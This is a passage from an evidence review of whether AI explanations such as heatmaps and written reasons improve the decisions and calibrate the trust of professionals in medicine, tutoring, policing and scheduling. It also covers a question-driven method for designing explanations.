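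The tasks also limit what a hospital can learn from the average. Participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend, judged whether beer reviews were positive and guessed whether a meal was high in fat, all of which people can attempt without professional training. Haag also excluded studies of numerical estimates and experiments in which the same people worked both with and without explanations. Those exclusions make the pooled experiments easier to compare, but they rule out many studies of professionals. Both would have excluded the ultrasound study by Nicolson and colleagues, though its result was similar. Predictions cut the clinicians' average error from 23.5 days to 15.7, and explanations did not significantly reduce it further.

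Some individual experiments do find a benefit. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension of radiology reports* (Genc, Ahsen and Zhang, 2025), 4,302 people on a crowd-work site sorted radiology reports into normal and abnormal, and explanations improved their performance. If the three groups were of equal size, the experiment could detect a difference as small as about 0.1, so its positive result is compatible with Haag's average. The participants were also lay people reading text, which is a very different task from radiologists reading scans.

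Engineers who study automation ask a similar question about transparency, which is how much of an automated system's reasoning a display shows. Rajabiyazdi pooled ten of their studies and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average.

### Compared with the better of the two alone

Instead of using prediction-only support, a hospital could let the clinician or the AI decide alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, from 74 papers published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 standard deviations.

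Explanations made no significant difference to this result. This is weaker evidence about explanations than Haag's because it comes largely from comparing separate experiments, which also differ in many other ways, whereas Haag compared groups within the same experiment. The type of participant made no significant difference either, although the collection included doctors, students and crowd workers.

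Whether the people or the AI were better at the task mattered much more. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same design for several tasks. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI again 73% and the two together only 69%. They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to follow advice about it.

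If so, a specialist who is more accurate than the AI is well placed to benefit from it, with or without an explanation. A less accurate specialist will probably reject some of the AI's right answers and make the joint result less accurate than the AI's alone. A design team should therefore find out whether its users are more accurate than the AI before spending much on explanations.

### The argument for feedback

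Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that these disappointing averages reflect the way researchers run experiments. People need outcome feedback, the right answer after each case, to learn when an AI is reliable. For example, a radiologist who saw biopsy results might learn that heatmaps along the edge of the lung usually accompany false alarms, a pattern she might never notice from the heatmaps alone.

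Berger and colleagues re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that the typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, without practice or feedback. Only 10 of the papers included any feedback on outcomes.

Berger and colleagues found that when people had explanations but no feedback, the combination of human and AI did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.31. When people had both, the combination did better by 0.30. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. The direction of these results stayed the same when they allowed in turn for each of the other factors that Vaccaro and colleagues had examined.

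The evidence for this plausible argument is thin. The positive figure rests on 24 results, and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. According to the supplement by Berger and colleagues, those results come from four papers, in which people predicted reoffending, judged reviews and answered law-school questions, labelled images, or classified pictures of leaves and livers. None of the 74 papers reported an experiment that gave feedback to some people but not others. The four papers may differ from the rest in some way unrelated to feedback, and Berger and colleagues call for experiments to settle the matter.

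Even if people given an AI's predictions and explanations do better than either the human or the AI alone, the explanations may not have helped, because predictions alone may produce the same gain. The paper on reoffending, whose participants received feedback, tested this directly by comparing explanations with predictions alone. According to Haag's summary, the AI's predictions improved accuracy but the explanations did not significantly add to this, so feedback was evidently not enough to make those explanations useful.

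Other kinds of feedback may not work. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, participants managed uninhabited vehicles by agreeing or disagreeing with automated advice. When their trust was inappropriate, some of them received a message telling them to take their time and check the display carefully. The messages had no effect on how accurately they used the advice, whereas a more transparent display made them faster and more accurate. Berger and colleagues gave people the right answer rather than a reminder to be careful, so this result does not refute theirs.

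A design team could test the idea before release by having users practise on old cases with known outcomes, showing explanations to half of them and only predictions to the rest. Feedback is harder to arrange during ordinary work because true outcomes often arrive late or not at all, and Berger and colleagues warn that late or unreliable feedback hinders learning.

### What happens to trust

Explanations seem to affect trust more than they affect performance. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 90 studies, found a correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust. The paper calls this both "moderate" and "weak", but "weak" is more accurate because the correlation accounts for only about 4% of the variation in trust. Still, if it came from comparing two groups of equal size, one with explanations and one without, it would amount to a standardised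 difference of about 0.4, more than four times Haag's figure for performance.

That comparison is only rough. The 90 studies cover different subjects, with 17 about data governance and ethics, and heterogeneity was high (I² = 78%). Thirty used qualitative methods such as interviews and observation, which do not easily produce a correlation. The analysis does not separate professionals from lay people. A correlation also cannot show which way the influence runs, since people who already trust a system may find it easier to understand.

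Two reviews focus on clinicians. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust* covers ten studies published by March 2023, including the seven on medical imaging mentioned earlier. Explanations increased trust in five studies and could raise or lower it in two, while the other three found no effect or reached no conclusion. This count gives a study of two physicians the same weight as a study of 295. The larger study asked physicians whether explanations increased their trust, and people are not always good judges of what has influenced them. All ten studies had at least a moderate risk of bias, and none tried to determine how much trust was appropriate.

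Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. They counted the results for each outcome, using only studies that had measured it explicitly:

| Outcome | Studies that measured it | Studies with a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 |
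| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 |

Some of the studies behind the figure for decisions, which looks nearly as good as the figure for trust, compared explained AI with no AI. For instance, Ud Din and colleagues count as positive a study in which neurosurgeons' accuracy rose from 82.5% unaided to 88.5% with explained predictions, although predictions alone raised it to 87.7%.

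The studies were also small, with a median of ten clinicians, and most had a high risk of bias. The largest had 118 participants, but they were not experts. In 21 of the 51 studies, researchers recorded what clinicians thought of the explanations without measuring whether their diagnoses changed. Ud Din and colleagues conclude that self-reports systematically overstate the benefit.

Reviews that go beyond medicine are no more conclusive. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* covers 20 papers on explainability. In some, explanations increased trust, and in others they raised cognitive load, slowed people down or left trust unchanged. In *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction*, Reinhard, Li and Peters (2026) reviewed 107 experiments with users and consider it still unclear how explanations, users' perceptions and real outcomes affect one another.

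Trust may make people accept more of an AI's advice, whether it is right or wrong. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), participants who trusted the AI more were more likely to switch from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, but less likely to keep a right answer when the AI was wrong. The harm cancelled out the benefit. For example, an explanation that increases a radiologist's trust might lead her to accept four more of the AI's right answers and correct four fewer of its errors. She would say in a survey that the explanation had helped, but her accuracy would not change.

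The last row of the table therefore matters most for expert users. Only six of the 51 imaging studies explicitly tested whether explanations made clinicians less likely to accept wrong outputs. Two found that they did, two found that they made clinicians more likely to accept them, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In the two studies where explanations helped, the researchers designed the display to make clinicians question the AI. One showed evidence for and against the diagnosis, and the other showed similar past cases instead of a heatmap.

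## What explanations did for experts in trials

Trials with professionals are fewer and smaller than the experiments behind the pooled averages, and no two use quite the same task. They are still the best evidence on how explanations affect people who already know the work.

### Small gains beyond the prediction

The ultrasound study by Nicolson and colleagues is the easiest to interpret, because the same ten clinicians worked in turn alone, with predictions, and with explanations. Their average error was 15.7 days with predictions and 14.3 with explanations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The published test compares these two stages as if they involved different people. Pairing each clinician's two results gives a 95% confidence interval that runs from an improvement of about 4.5 days to a worsening of about 1.7. So the explanations may have helped somewhat or done slight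 harm, but they almost certainly helped less than the predictions, which reduced the error by nearly eight days.

The clinicians' confidence in their estimates rose from 3.33 to 3.39 on a five-point scale when they saw explanations, a tiny but statistically significant increase. Their agreement with the statement "I trust the algorithm" fell from 3.30 to 3.00, but not significantly. Their comfort with the idea of using such algorithms in their own practice fell significantly by the end of the study, from 4.30 to 3.50, but this drop reflects the whole experience and not just the explanations.

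The system alone was off by 9.4 days on average, so the clinicians would have been more accurate if they had accepted every estimate. But they did not usually estimate a fetus's age by eye, and they could not measure the head to check the system, so the study is a poor guide to how they would use explanations in their ordinary work.

The neurosurgeons mentioned in the previous section had a more familiar task. Ud Din and colleagues report that 35 of them read 25 brain MRI scans in the same three steps, with heatmaps as the explanations. Their accuracy was 87.7% with predictions and 88.5% with explanations, a difference of seven readings out of 875 if every surgeon read every scan. The heatmaps led some surgeons to change their answers, but 31% of those changes were wrong. In another trial, 16 orthopaedists became no more accurate when researchers added coloured heatmaps to the AI's predictions.

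Ud Din and colleagues also describe a trial in a working emergency department, where an AI system showed 45 physicians its predictions with heatmaps while they interpreted chest X-rays for signs of COVID-19. The system was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. This is weak evidence about heatmaps in particular, since the predictions had no effect either, but it is a reason not to assume that people will behave on a busy ward as they do in an experiment. A different system, tried with real patients at three centres, did improve diagnosis significantly.

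Some small studies report much better results. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists assessed 912 images, first without heatmaps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they read about 25% faster. But they had already seen the images once, and no comparison group read them twice without heatmaps, so the study cannot show how much of the improvement came from the explanations.

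### Better for some clinicians, worse for others

With explanations, six of the ten clinicians in the ultrasound study became more accurate and four less accurate. The two who improved most each cut their average error by 7.1 days, and the two who worsened most increased theirs by 4.4 and 4.6 days.

Some of this spread must be chance, because anyone's average error over 65 images would differ slightly on another day. But the clinicians' own opinions suggest that some of it was real. Clinicians whose errors had fallen tended to say afterwards that the explanations had helped them (a correlation of 0.74). One exception was the clinician whose error grew most, who wrote that it was interesting to see how the AI had reached its estimate.

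Several of the changes seem to reflect how much the clinicians used the system, rather than how well they judged it. One clinician's estimates fell within the system's suggested range 49% of the time with predictions alone and 98% of the time with explanations. Since the system was much more accurate than she was, following it more would have improved her results even if she had learned nothing about when it was wrong. The clinician who lost interest and stopped revealing the predictions went from 97% agreement to 69%, and her error grew. Two others agreed with the system every time at both stages, so the explanations had little to change. Across the group, clinicians relied on the system appropriately in 65.8% of cases with predictions alone and 69.2% with explanations, which was not a significant difference.

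Nicolson and colleagues found that only clinicians' opinions of the explanations after using them predicted who would benefit. Age, clinical experience, experience with AI, and opinions of AI did not. With ten participants, the study could have detected only a very strong predictor, so experience may still matter. The result suggests that a hospital would learn more about which clinicians explanations will help from a trial run than from asking staff about their background.

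Even after use, experts' opinions of explanations may not be a reliable guide to the explanations' effects. Nicolson and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier study of prescribing, in which how useful clinicians said the explanations were did not correlate with how much the explanations influenced them.

Nicolson and colleagues suspect that much of the variation came from an unfamiliar format that matched nobody's usual way of reasoning. They doubt that tailoring explanations to each person is the solution, and would rather look for a format that most clinicians use in the same way, perhaps with training. Their study tested only one format with one set of instructions, so it cannot show which approach is better.

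### Nurse schedulers who looked less at the schedule

Unlike the ultrasound study, *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) recorded where participants looked. Sixteen hospital staff, 12 ward managers or their assistants and four nurses, wore eye-tracking glasses while reviewing a monthly shift plan for a ward of 22 nurses. They accepted or declined each of six suggested changes, such as giving one nurse a day off, once with explanations and once without.

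A rule-based program produced the suggestions by looking for single changes that would reduce understaffing, overstaffing and breaches of working-time rules. The explanation under each suggestion was a single line naming the problem that the change would reduce most, for example "reduction of overstaffing". These explanations were brief but faithful to how the program worked.

Participants accepted an average of 4.44 suggestions without explanations and 4.50 with them. Their confidence in their decisions and their trust in the system also barely changed. Yet most of their interview comments about the explanations were favourable, and several participants said that explanations made them more willing to act on the advice.

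With explanations, participants spent more of their viewing time on the suggestions (a median of 23.7%, up from 18.8%) and less on the shift plan (63.5%, down from 71.2%). Rollwagen and colleagues conclude that the explanations replaced some of the participants' own checking, and that people may have felt reassured simply because a reason was given.

This may be right, but the shift in attention could also be harmless. An explanation adds text to the list of suggestions, and anyone who reads it will spend a larger share of their time there. Average time on the plan fell from 124 seconds to 104, but the researchers found no reliable change in absolute viewing time. A planner who has been told that a change reduces overstaffing may also need less time to confirm it. The study did not classify the suggestions as good or bad, so it cannot show whether looking less at the plan led anyone to accept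 a bad suggestion. Including a few harmful suggestions among the six would have tested this directly. The explanations were also easy to miss, and three participants never noticed them.

### Physicians outside their speciality

Clinicians who know less about a task might gain more from an explanation. The main evidence for this is *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023), a study of 106 radiologists and 117 physicians in internal or emergency medicine in the United States and Canada. The internal and emergency medicine physicians often look at chest X-rays but have little formal training in reading them.

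Each participant reviewed eight patients' X-rays, each with a short clinical history, written findings and a suggested diagnosis. On half of the X-rays, arrows pointed to the area that supported the diagnosis. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. A senior radiologist had actually prepared all the advice, including the arrows, and every diagnosis was correct.

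On the six cases that the researchers could analyse, arrows raised non-specialists' accuracy by 5.7 percentage points, which was statistically significant, and radiologists' accuracy by 3.4 points, which was not. The trial is good evidence that arrows helped physicians overall, but weak evidence that they helped non-specialists more than radiologists. The published significance levels imply a margin of error of about 7 points either way on the gap of about 2 points between the groups. The paper presents the result as a benefit for non-specialists only, but a significant effect in one group and a non-significant effect in the other don't establish that the effects differ.

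The radiologists also had little room to improve. When advice labelled as coming from an AI included arrows, they were right 94.6% of the time, compared with 86.8% for the non-specialists. The arrows seem to have helped the radiologists considerably on the hardest case.

The most serious limitation is that the advice was never wrong. Participants gave their diagnosis by agreeing or disagreeing with the suggestion, so accuracy in this experiment was the same as agreement. An arrow could therefore have raised a physician's score either by helping her see a real abnormality or by making her more likely to agree. Gaube and colleagues deliberately used only correct advice, to test an ideal system. In their earlier experiment with the same X-rays, physicians had often failed to reject wrong advice, and the researchers expect these participants would have failed too.

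Other trials do not show that explanations mainly help less expert users. Ud Din and colleagues reported that 16 clinicians' accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9% in the trial mentioned earlier that replaced heatmaps with similar past cases, and that specialist readers benefited most. Two years after the X-ray trial, researchers compared trained tutors with lay people and found no significant gain in accuracy from explanations. Their trial included wrong advice, unlike the X-ray trial.

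### When the advice is wrong

Nicolson and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Jacobs and colleagues in which explanations attached to an AI's wrong recommendations made clinicians' choices of antidepressants worse. This is discouraging because an explanation is potentially most valuable when the AI is wrong.

Later trials have mostly failed to show that ordinary explanations protect professionals from following wrong AI suggestions. The largest trial that Ud Din and colleagues found had 92 radiologists, who made 2,760 decisions. Heatmaps, with or without numerical details, did not make them less likely to follow wrong suggestions. Researchers had designed these explanations by hand, so the result cannot be due to poor output from a heatmap algorithm. But each radiologist saw only one kind of display, and the groups may have been too small to detect a small reduction.

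In a smaller trial, ten clinicians went along with the AI 86% of the time, whatever form of explanation they saw, although the researchers had deliberately included cases that the AI got wrong. In another, with six clinicians, explanations raised confidence in wrong predictions as well as right ones. An eye-tracking study suggests one reason for such results. Physicians looked at the explanations no more when the advice was unsafe than when it was safe, so they may miss clues to an error even when the explanation contains them.

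The clearest account of how explanations affect people's responses to right and wrong advice comes from education. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 professionally trained tutors and 48 lay people to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. They counted praise as effective if it was specific and credited the student's effort rather than her ability. After a short training module, everyone judged 20 examples under each of five conditions: without AI, with a language model's verdict alone, and with the verdict plus a written reason, highlighted words or both. The researchers chose examples so that the model was right in 16 of every 20.

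The choice was between two answers, so a participant who rejected a wrong verdict had automatically found the right one.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors, verdict only | 79.4% | 34.0% | 70.3% |
| Tutors, with written reason | 84.4% | 25.0% | 72.6% |
| Lay people, verdict only | 86.6% | 24.5% | 74.2% |
| Lay people, with written reason | 88.5% | 20.3% | 74.8% |

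Across all participants, written reasons made people significantly more likely to accept the model's verdict, whether it was right or wrong. Highlighting had no significant effect in either case. None of the explanations significantly changed accuracy, but they took time. Tutors spent about 6 seconds on each example with the verdict alone and about 10 seconds with a written reason.

The tutors' small gain depends on how often the model is right. With written reasons, they accepted 5 percentage points more of the right advice but corrected 9 points less of the wrong advice. When the model is right 80% of the time, the net effect is a gain of about 2 points in their accuracy. The break-even point is about 64%, based on the formula given earlier for combining agreement and error recovery. Below that, the same written reasons would be expected to lower tutors' accuracy.

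### Whether expertise protects

Tutors were more sceptical of the AI than lay people, but hardly better at telling when it was wrong. With the verdict alone, they corrected 34% of the model's errors, compared with 24.5% for lay people, but they also rejected more of its right answers. They accepted right advice 13 percentage points more often than wrong advice, compared with 11 points for lay people. With written reasons, the gap was 9 points for both groups.

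The tutors were also no better at the task than the lay people. Without AI, tutors were right 69.6% of the time and lay people 71.4%, a difference that could easily be chance. The tutors were young, averaging 22 years old, and the lay people had just taken the same training module. The model was right 80% of the time, so the lay people got better results overall because they were more willing to follow it. Chen and colleagues describe the tutors as experts who relied on the AI too little, but people with a professional title are not necessarily experts at every judgement in their field. The result fits Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that people add to an AI's accuracy mainly when they are better than it at the task.

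Retired police officers were similarly sceptical. Mehrotra, Gadiraju and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, asked 12 former Dutch officers and 180 lay people to choose where police should patrol. In each of eight rounds, participants read investigation notes, picked a place on a map, saw the AI's choice and then made a final decision. Some saw only the AI's choice, while others also saw an explanation in text, graphics or both.

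The officers who saw text and graphics together reported more trust than the other officers, averaging 61 compared with 41 on a scale from −100 to 100, but their decisions were no better. With 12 officers split among four conditions, about three in each, one unusually trusting officer could account for much of the difference in trust. Among the 180 lay people, the form of explanation had no significant effect on trust.

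On average, the officers chose correctly in four of the eight rounds and the lay people in three. Nobody can know where a crime would have happened, so the researchers decided in advance which choices counted as correct. They made the AI right in four rounds and the notes right in five. An officer who ignored the AI and followed the notes every time would have scored slightly better than the average officer. The study provides little evidence that experience or explanations helped anyone decide which source to believe.

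Experience did affect how people approached the AI. Half the officers wrote that they had reasoned for themselves before looking at the AI's recommendation. Twelve of the lay people said that when an explanation was hard to understand, they followed the AI because working out whether it was right took too much effort, so complicated explanations had the opposite of their intended effect. The officers' approach protects better against following the AI unchecked, but Mehrotra and colleagues point out that it also invites confirmation bias, since officers used the AI to confirm what they already thought.

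Experience in a field may not help people read an explanation correctly. The nurse schedulers rated their knowledge of scheduling highly, but many misread a chart in another part of the trial. The chart showed staffing forecasts with a shaded band, which was wider on days when the forecast was less certain. When the researchers asked which days were most uncertain, many participants picked the day when the band reached its highest point, even when a note on the screen explained how to read it. Adding the band also lowered their confidence in their decisions from 5.0 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale.

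### Why professionals gain so little

Experts may need explanations less. The X-ray trial gives this idea some support, because the radiologists were already close to perfect and the written findings indicated where to look. The idea fits the other trials less well. The clinicians in the ultrasound study were off by more than three weeks when working alone, and the tutors got about three in ten judgements wrong. Both groups had plenty of room to improve, but explanations made no significant difference to their accuracy.

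Another possibility is that experts dismiss reasoning unlike their own. In *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024) showed X-rays of arms, hands and shoulders to 12 British radiographers with postgraduate training in writing diagnostic reports. The radiographers gave their own diagnosis, then saw a heatmap, and then the AI's verdict of normal or abnormal. When they thought an X-ray was abnormal, they disagreed with the heatmap's location 45.8% of the time. They trusted the AI more when they agreed with it, and their trust followed agreement with the heatmap more closely than agreement with the verdict. Hardly any said the AI would change their decision.

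The radiographers may have been right to dismiss the heatmaps. The researchers had no independent diagnoses and used the radiographers' own majority opinion as the right answer. An AI that spotted something most of them had missed would therefore be marked wrong, so the results don't show whether the radiographers' criticism was sound or merely stubborn.

Giving experts reasons in their own terms does not necessarily increase their trust. In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust*, Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2024) had 20 radiologists from seven Dutch medical centres look for lung nodules on CT scans. Everyone saw the nodules the AI detected, whether it classed each as benign or malignant, and how confident it was. Half also saw each nodule's diameter, density, edges and location, features radiologists use to judge whether a nodule is dangerous.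 After seven scans, trust had fallen significantly in the group with these explanations. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they changed their assessments.

The explanations may have lowered trust because the radiologists could check them. Ewals and colleagues suggest that trust suffers when the listed features do not consistently support the AI's estimate of malignancy. There was no reason to expect consistent support here, because two radiologists had written the descriptions by hand and the AI had calculated its estimates separately. The participants did not know this, and losing some trust was a reasonable response to a plausible list of features that did not describe how the AI had worked.

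Professionals' dismissal of an AI's reasoning can explain why trust sometimes falls, but it doesn't explain all the results. The nurse schedulers liked their explanations but still accepted the same number of suggestions. The tutors found written reasons persuasive enough to accept more of the model's errors. Over-reliance would be a much smaller problem if professionals always rejected an AI's reasoning.

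Most of these trials may also have been too small to detect a benefit from explanations, and none could have detected one as small as the pooled average. However, the ultrasound study was large enough to detect the benefit of predictions, and its results are hard to reconcile with an equally large benefit from explanations. A small sample also cannot explain why written reasons made tutors and lay people significantly more likely to follow wrong advice.

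Sample size matters most for the claim that explanations help non-specialists more than specialists. If the 2-point difference between the groups in the X-ray trial is real, researchers using the same design would need about twenty times as many participants, or more than 4,000 physicians, to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Gaube and colleagues had planned for 256 and could recruit only 223. Asking each physician to read more than a handful of X-rays would reduce the number of physicians needed, and including harder cases would give the radiologists more room to improve. A new trial would also have to include some wrong advice.

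## Finding out what an expert needs explained

In most of these trials, researchers chose which explanation the professionals received. A radiologist might get a heatmap but want to know whether the system works on patients with metal implants. *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) proposes a procedure that starts from users' questions, which a product team tried with a hospital.

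### From a decision to a list of questions

The team first watches experts make the decision, or has them describe how they make it, and notes each point where they choose what to do. It then asks the experts what they would want to know about the AI at each point, why, and what a good answer would look like. The reasons matter because two doctors may both ask why a patient is high-risk, but the same chart is unlikely to satisfy both if one hopes to find something to treat and the other is wondering whether to ignore the system.

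Next, the team sorts the questions. The question bank that Liao and colleagues compiled from interviews with designers has nine categories: how the system works in general, why it gave this output, why it didn't give another, what would happen if the input changed in a particular way, what would change the output, what would leave it the same, how well the system performs, what data it learned from, and what its output means. The categories came from what existing explanation algorithms could answer, and 46 of the 170 user questions that came up in the interviews did not fit. Some of these concerned a single product, but others revealed gaps, such as how the system had changed over time. The designers were also reporting other people's questions, so the bank is best used as a checklist after a team has asked its own users.

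Finally, designers and engineers work out what information the system can truthfully supply to answer each group of questions, though for some questions there is none.

The hospital in the trial project wanted to predict which patients would suffer events such as an unplanned admission. Nine doctors and research nurses, four of them from the technology company, came up with 54 questions. All nine asked why a patient had a particular risk, six asked how to lower it, and five asked about the training data. Four asked about performance. They wanted to know where the system was weak, for example which patients it might work worse for, and none of them mentioned a standard measure of accuracy.

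To answer the question about lowering risk, the team used an algorithm that finds which changes to a patient's data would most lower the predicted risk. Its first suggestions included things nobody can change, such as a past visit to the emergency department. The engineers excluded these, and the designers linked the remaining suggestions to practical help, such as ordering a pneumonia vaccine or finding a stop-smoking programme.

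The team's answer about weaknesses was less satisfactory. The engineers doubted they could give a useful general description of where the system failed, so the interface showed the uncertainty of each prediction instead. But a system can report low uncertainty and still be wrong about a kind of patient it has rarely seen, which is what worried the clinicians. Liao and colleagues left the final design and its last round of user research out of their paper for commercial reasons. The project therefore shows that a team can follow the procedure, but not that doing so improves decisions.

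### An alert on a hospital ward

Suppose a hospital is introducing a system that uses vital signs and blood tests to estimate each patient's risk of needing intensive care within 12 hours. When the estimate passes 25%, the system alerts a nurse. She decides whether to leave what she is doing and, once at the bedside, whether to call a doctor. The doctor decides whether to order tests, start treatment or move the patient. Later, the ward manager decides whether to keep the alerts.

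| Who asks | Question | What the hospital can truthfully show |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse, on seeing the alert | How sure is it? | How often patients with this score went on to need intensive care |
| Nurse, at the bedside | Why this patient? | The readings that raised the score most, with times and normal ranges |
| Nurse, at the bedside | Why not the man in the next bed? | The readings that account for most of the difference between their scores |
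| Doctor | What data did it use? | A dated list of inputs, and what the system cannot see, such as written notes |
| Doctor | What if that blood sample was bad? | The score recalculated with a different value |
| Doctor | What would lower the risk? | The treatment guideline for the problem, not the model's output |
| Ward manager | Where does it fail? | Missed cases and false alarms for each group of patients |

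Only the two "why" questions need an explanation algorithm, and different algorithms may rank the same readings differently. The hospital can answer the other questions from its records, its guidelines, a rerun of the model or a study of past performance. These answers can be simple. For example, if the scores are well calibrated, about three in four patients with a risk score of 25% will not need intensive care. A nurse who doesn't know this may decide after a few false alarms that the system is broken.

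The question about lowering the risk is the most dangerous one to answer from the model, because the model has learned which readings accompany deterioration but not what happens when a doctor changes them. Suppose low blood oxygen contributed most to the alert. A counterfactual explanation might correctly show that the alert would disappear if the patient's oxygen level rose from 90% to 96%. Giving her oxygen could raise the level and silence the alert while the pneumonia that had lowered it got worse.

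### What professionals say they need

Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, interviewed 16 staff at an HIV clinic in South Carolina and showed them a mock-up of a system that predicts whether a patient's treatment will stop controlling the virus. Wu and colleagues conclude that staff mostly wanted explanations when the system disagreed with them. This is plausible, since the designers behind the question bank also said that users ask "why" after a surprising output. But the direct evidence is a quotation from one participant, who said they would probably not open an explanation if the system's rating matched their own, and the paper doesn't report how many others shared this view. If most clinicians behave this way, they will rarely open an optional explanation when they agree with the AI, so these explanations will rarely expose an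 error that the clinician and the AI share.

One staff member said a risk assessment was unnecessary because the patient's viral load already showed the risk, and asked for something to act on. Several wanted the system to consider housing, money and family support. Another wanted to know when the clinic had recorded facts such as drug use, which staff may not update at every visit.

Some of these requests would be hard to meet truthfully. Two participants wanted the system to divide a patient's risk among its causes, so that if half came from a lack of transport, they could deal with that first. The mock-up used LIME, whose weights describe the model and don't show how much the patient's risk would fall if someone arranged transport to the clinic.

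Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed 15 German professionals, mostly cardiologists, about a prototype that warns of worsening heart failure. Everyone saw the same patient's case explained in three ways, and 12 preferred a bar chart of feature attributions. Some also wanted to see normal ranges and how the laboratory values had changed, since a steep rise can matter more than a single reading. A team could provide both without a new explanation algorithm. The cardiologists also recognised the danger of counterfactuals. One worried that a table linking higher haemoglobin to lower risk might prompt someone to give an inappropriate blood transfusion.

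AI experts may not anticipate what expert users need explained. Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how to use the output and act on it in their existing work, while the AI experts focused more on technical characteristics and performance figures. Clinicians' needs also varied with their role, so a team should interview nurses as well as doctors.

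However, professionals may also want performance figures. Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, spoke to five Danish psychologists who screen patients for online therapy. The psychologists valued seeing the uncertainty of each prediction and the evidence for and against it, but also wanted ongoing data on how well the system performed.

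### The limits of asking

Professionals can be wrong about what would help them. The nurse schedulers in the eye-tracking trial mostly liked the explanations they were given, but the explanations made almost no difference to how many suggestions they accepted. *To explain or not to explain?* cites experimental evidence that explanations can even make wrong predictions harder to recognise.

Interviews about prototypes are especially limited because participants rarely see the system fail, so they can't learn what would have helped them notice a failure. Haas and colleagues showed all participants one case, which two cardiologists had already judged plausible. Ten participants said the bar chart fitted their clinical reasoning, and some may have liked it for that reason. But an explanation that only confirms what a cardiologist already thinks gives her no reason to decide differently. Researchers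 also need to check participants' reports of their own understanding. Twelve said the counterfactual table helped them understand the prediction, but six had at first mistaken its separate scenarios for successive measurements of one patient.

People also tend to ask for things they have already seen. The designers whom Liao and colleagues interviewed recalled only three user questions about counterfactuals, but saw several uses for counterfactual explanations once the researchers suggested them.

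A team should therefore treat each request for an explanation as a hypothesis about what would help. It can collect past cases in which experts wrongly followed or overruled the AI, and ask what information would have changed their minds. It can then test whether experts make better decisions with that information than with the AI's prediction alone.

### Validation evidence or reasons for each output

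Some researchers doubt that experts need reasons for single outputs. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current methods are unlikely to provide trust, transparency or protection from bias in decisions about individual patients. They consider thorough validation, including tests on external data, a more direct way to achieve these aims. According to *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's account of a talk by Ghassemi, explanations can and should still help people audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases.

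Later reviews have not settled the dispute. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*, a systematic review, found 27 publications arguing that explainability is not an ethical requirement and 17 arguing that it is. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications and found neither a consensus nor a trend.

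Ghassemi and colleagues argue that clinicians often cannot tell whether an explanation of a single output is sensible, so they fall back on intuition. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) reply in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* that this applies mostly to images, where doctors have to guess what feature the system responded to. In health records, each input has a clear meaning, so a doctor who learns that a patient's glucose drove a prediction can consider whether that makes sense. But the Dutch lung-nodule trial showed that an explanation a doctor can read is not necessarily faithful.

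Supporters of explanation also argue that it exposes errors that validation misses. Blackman and Veerapen discuss a model that treated asthma as protection against severe pneumonia. Asthmatic patients had done well because hospitals gave them intensive care. Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would probably have confirmed the pattern, so someone had to look at what the model had learned. Critics reply that better data about treatment would have corrected the error, which may be true, but somebody first had to notice that the data were missing. The example is a better argument for auditing a model before release, which Ghassemi supports, than for showing a doctor the model's reasons with every patient. Cinà and colleagues think that users can help with this monitoring by reporting implausible reasons, though the trials with professionals have produced little evidence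 that explanations help them catch wrong outputs.

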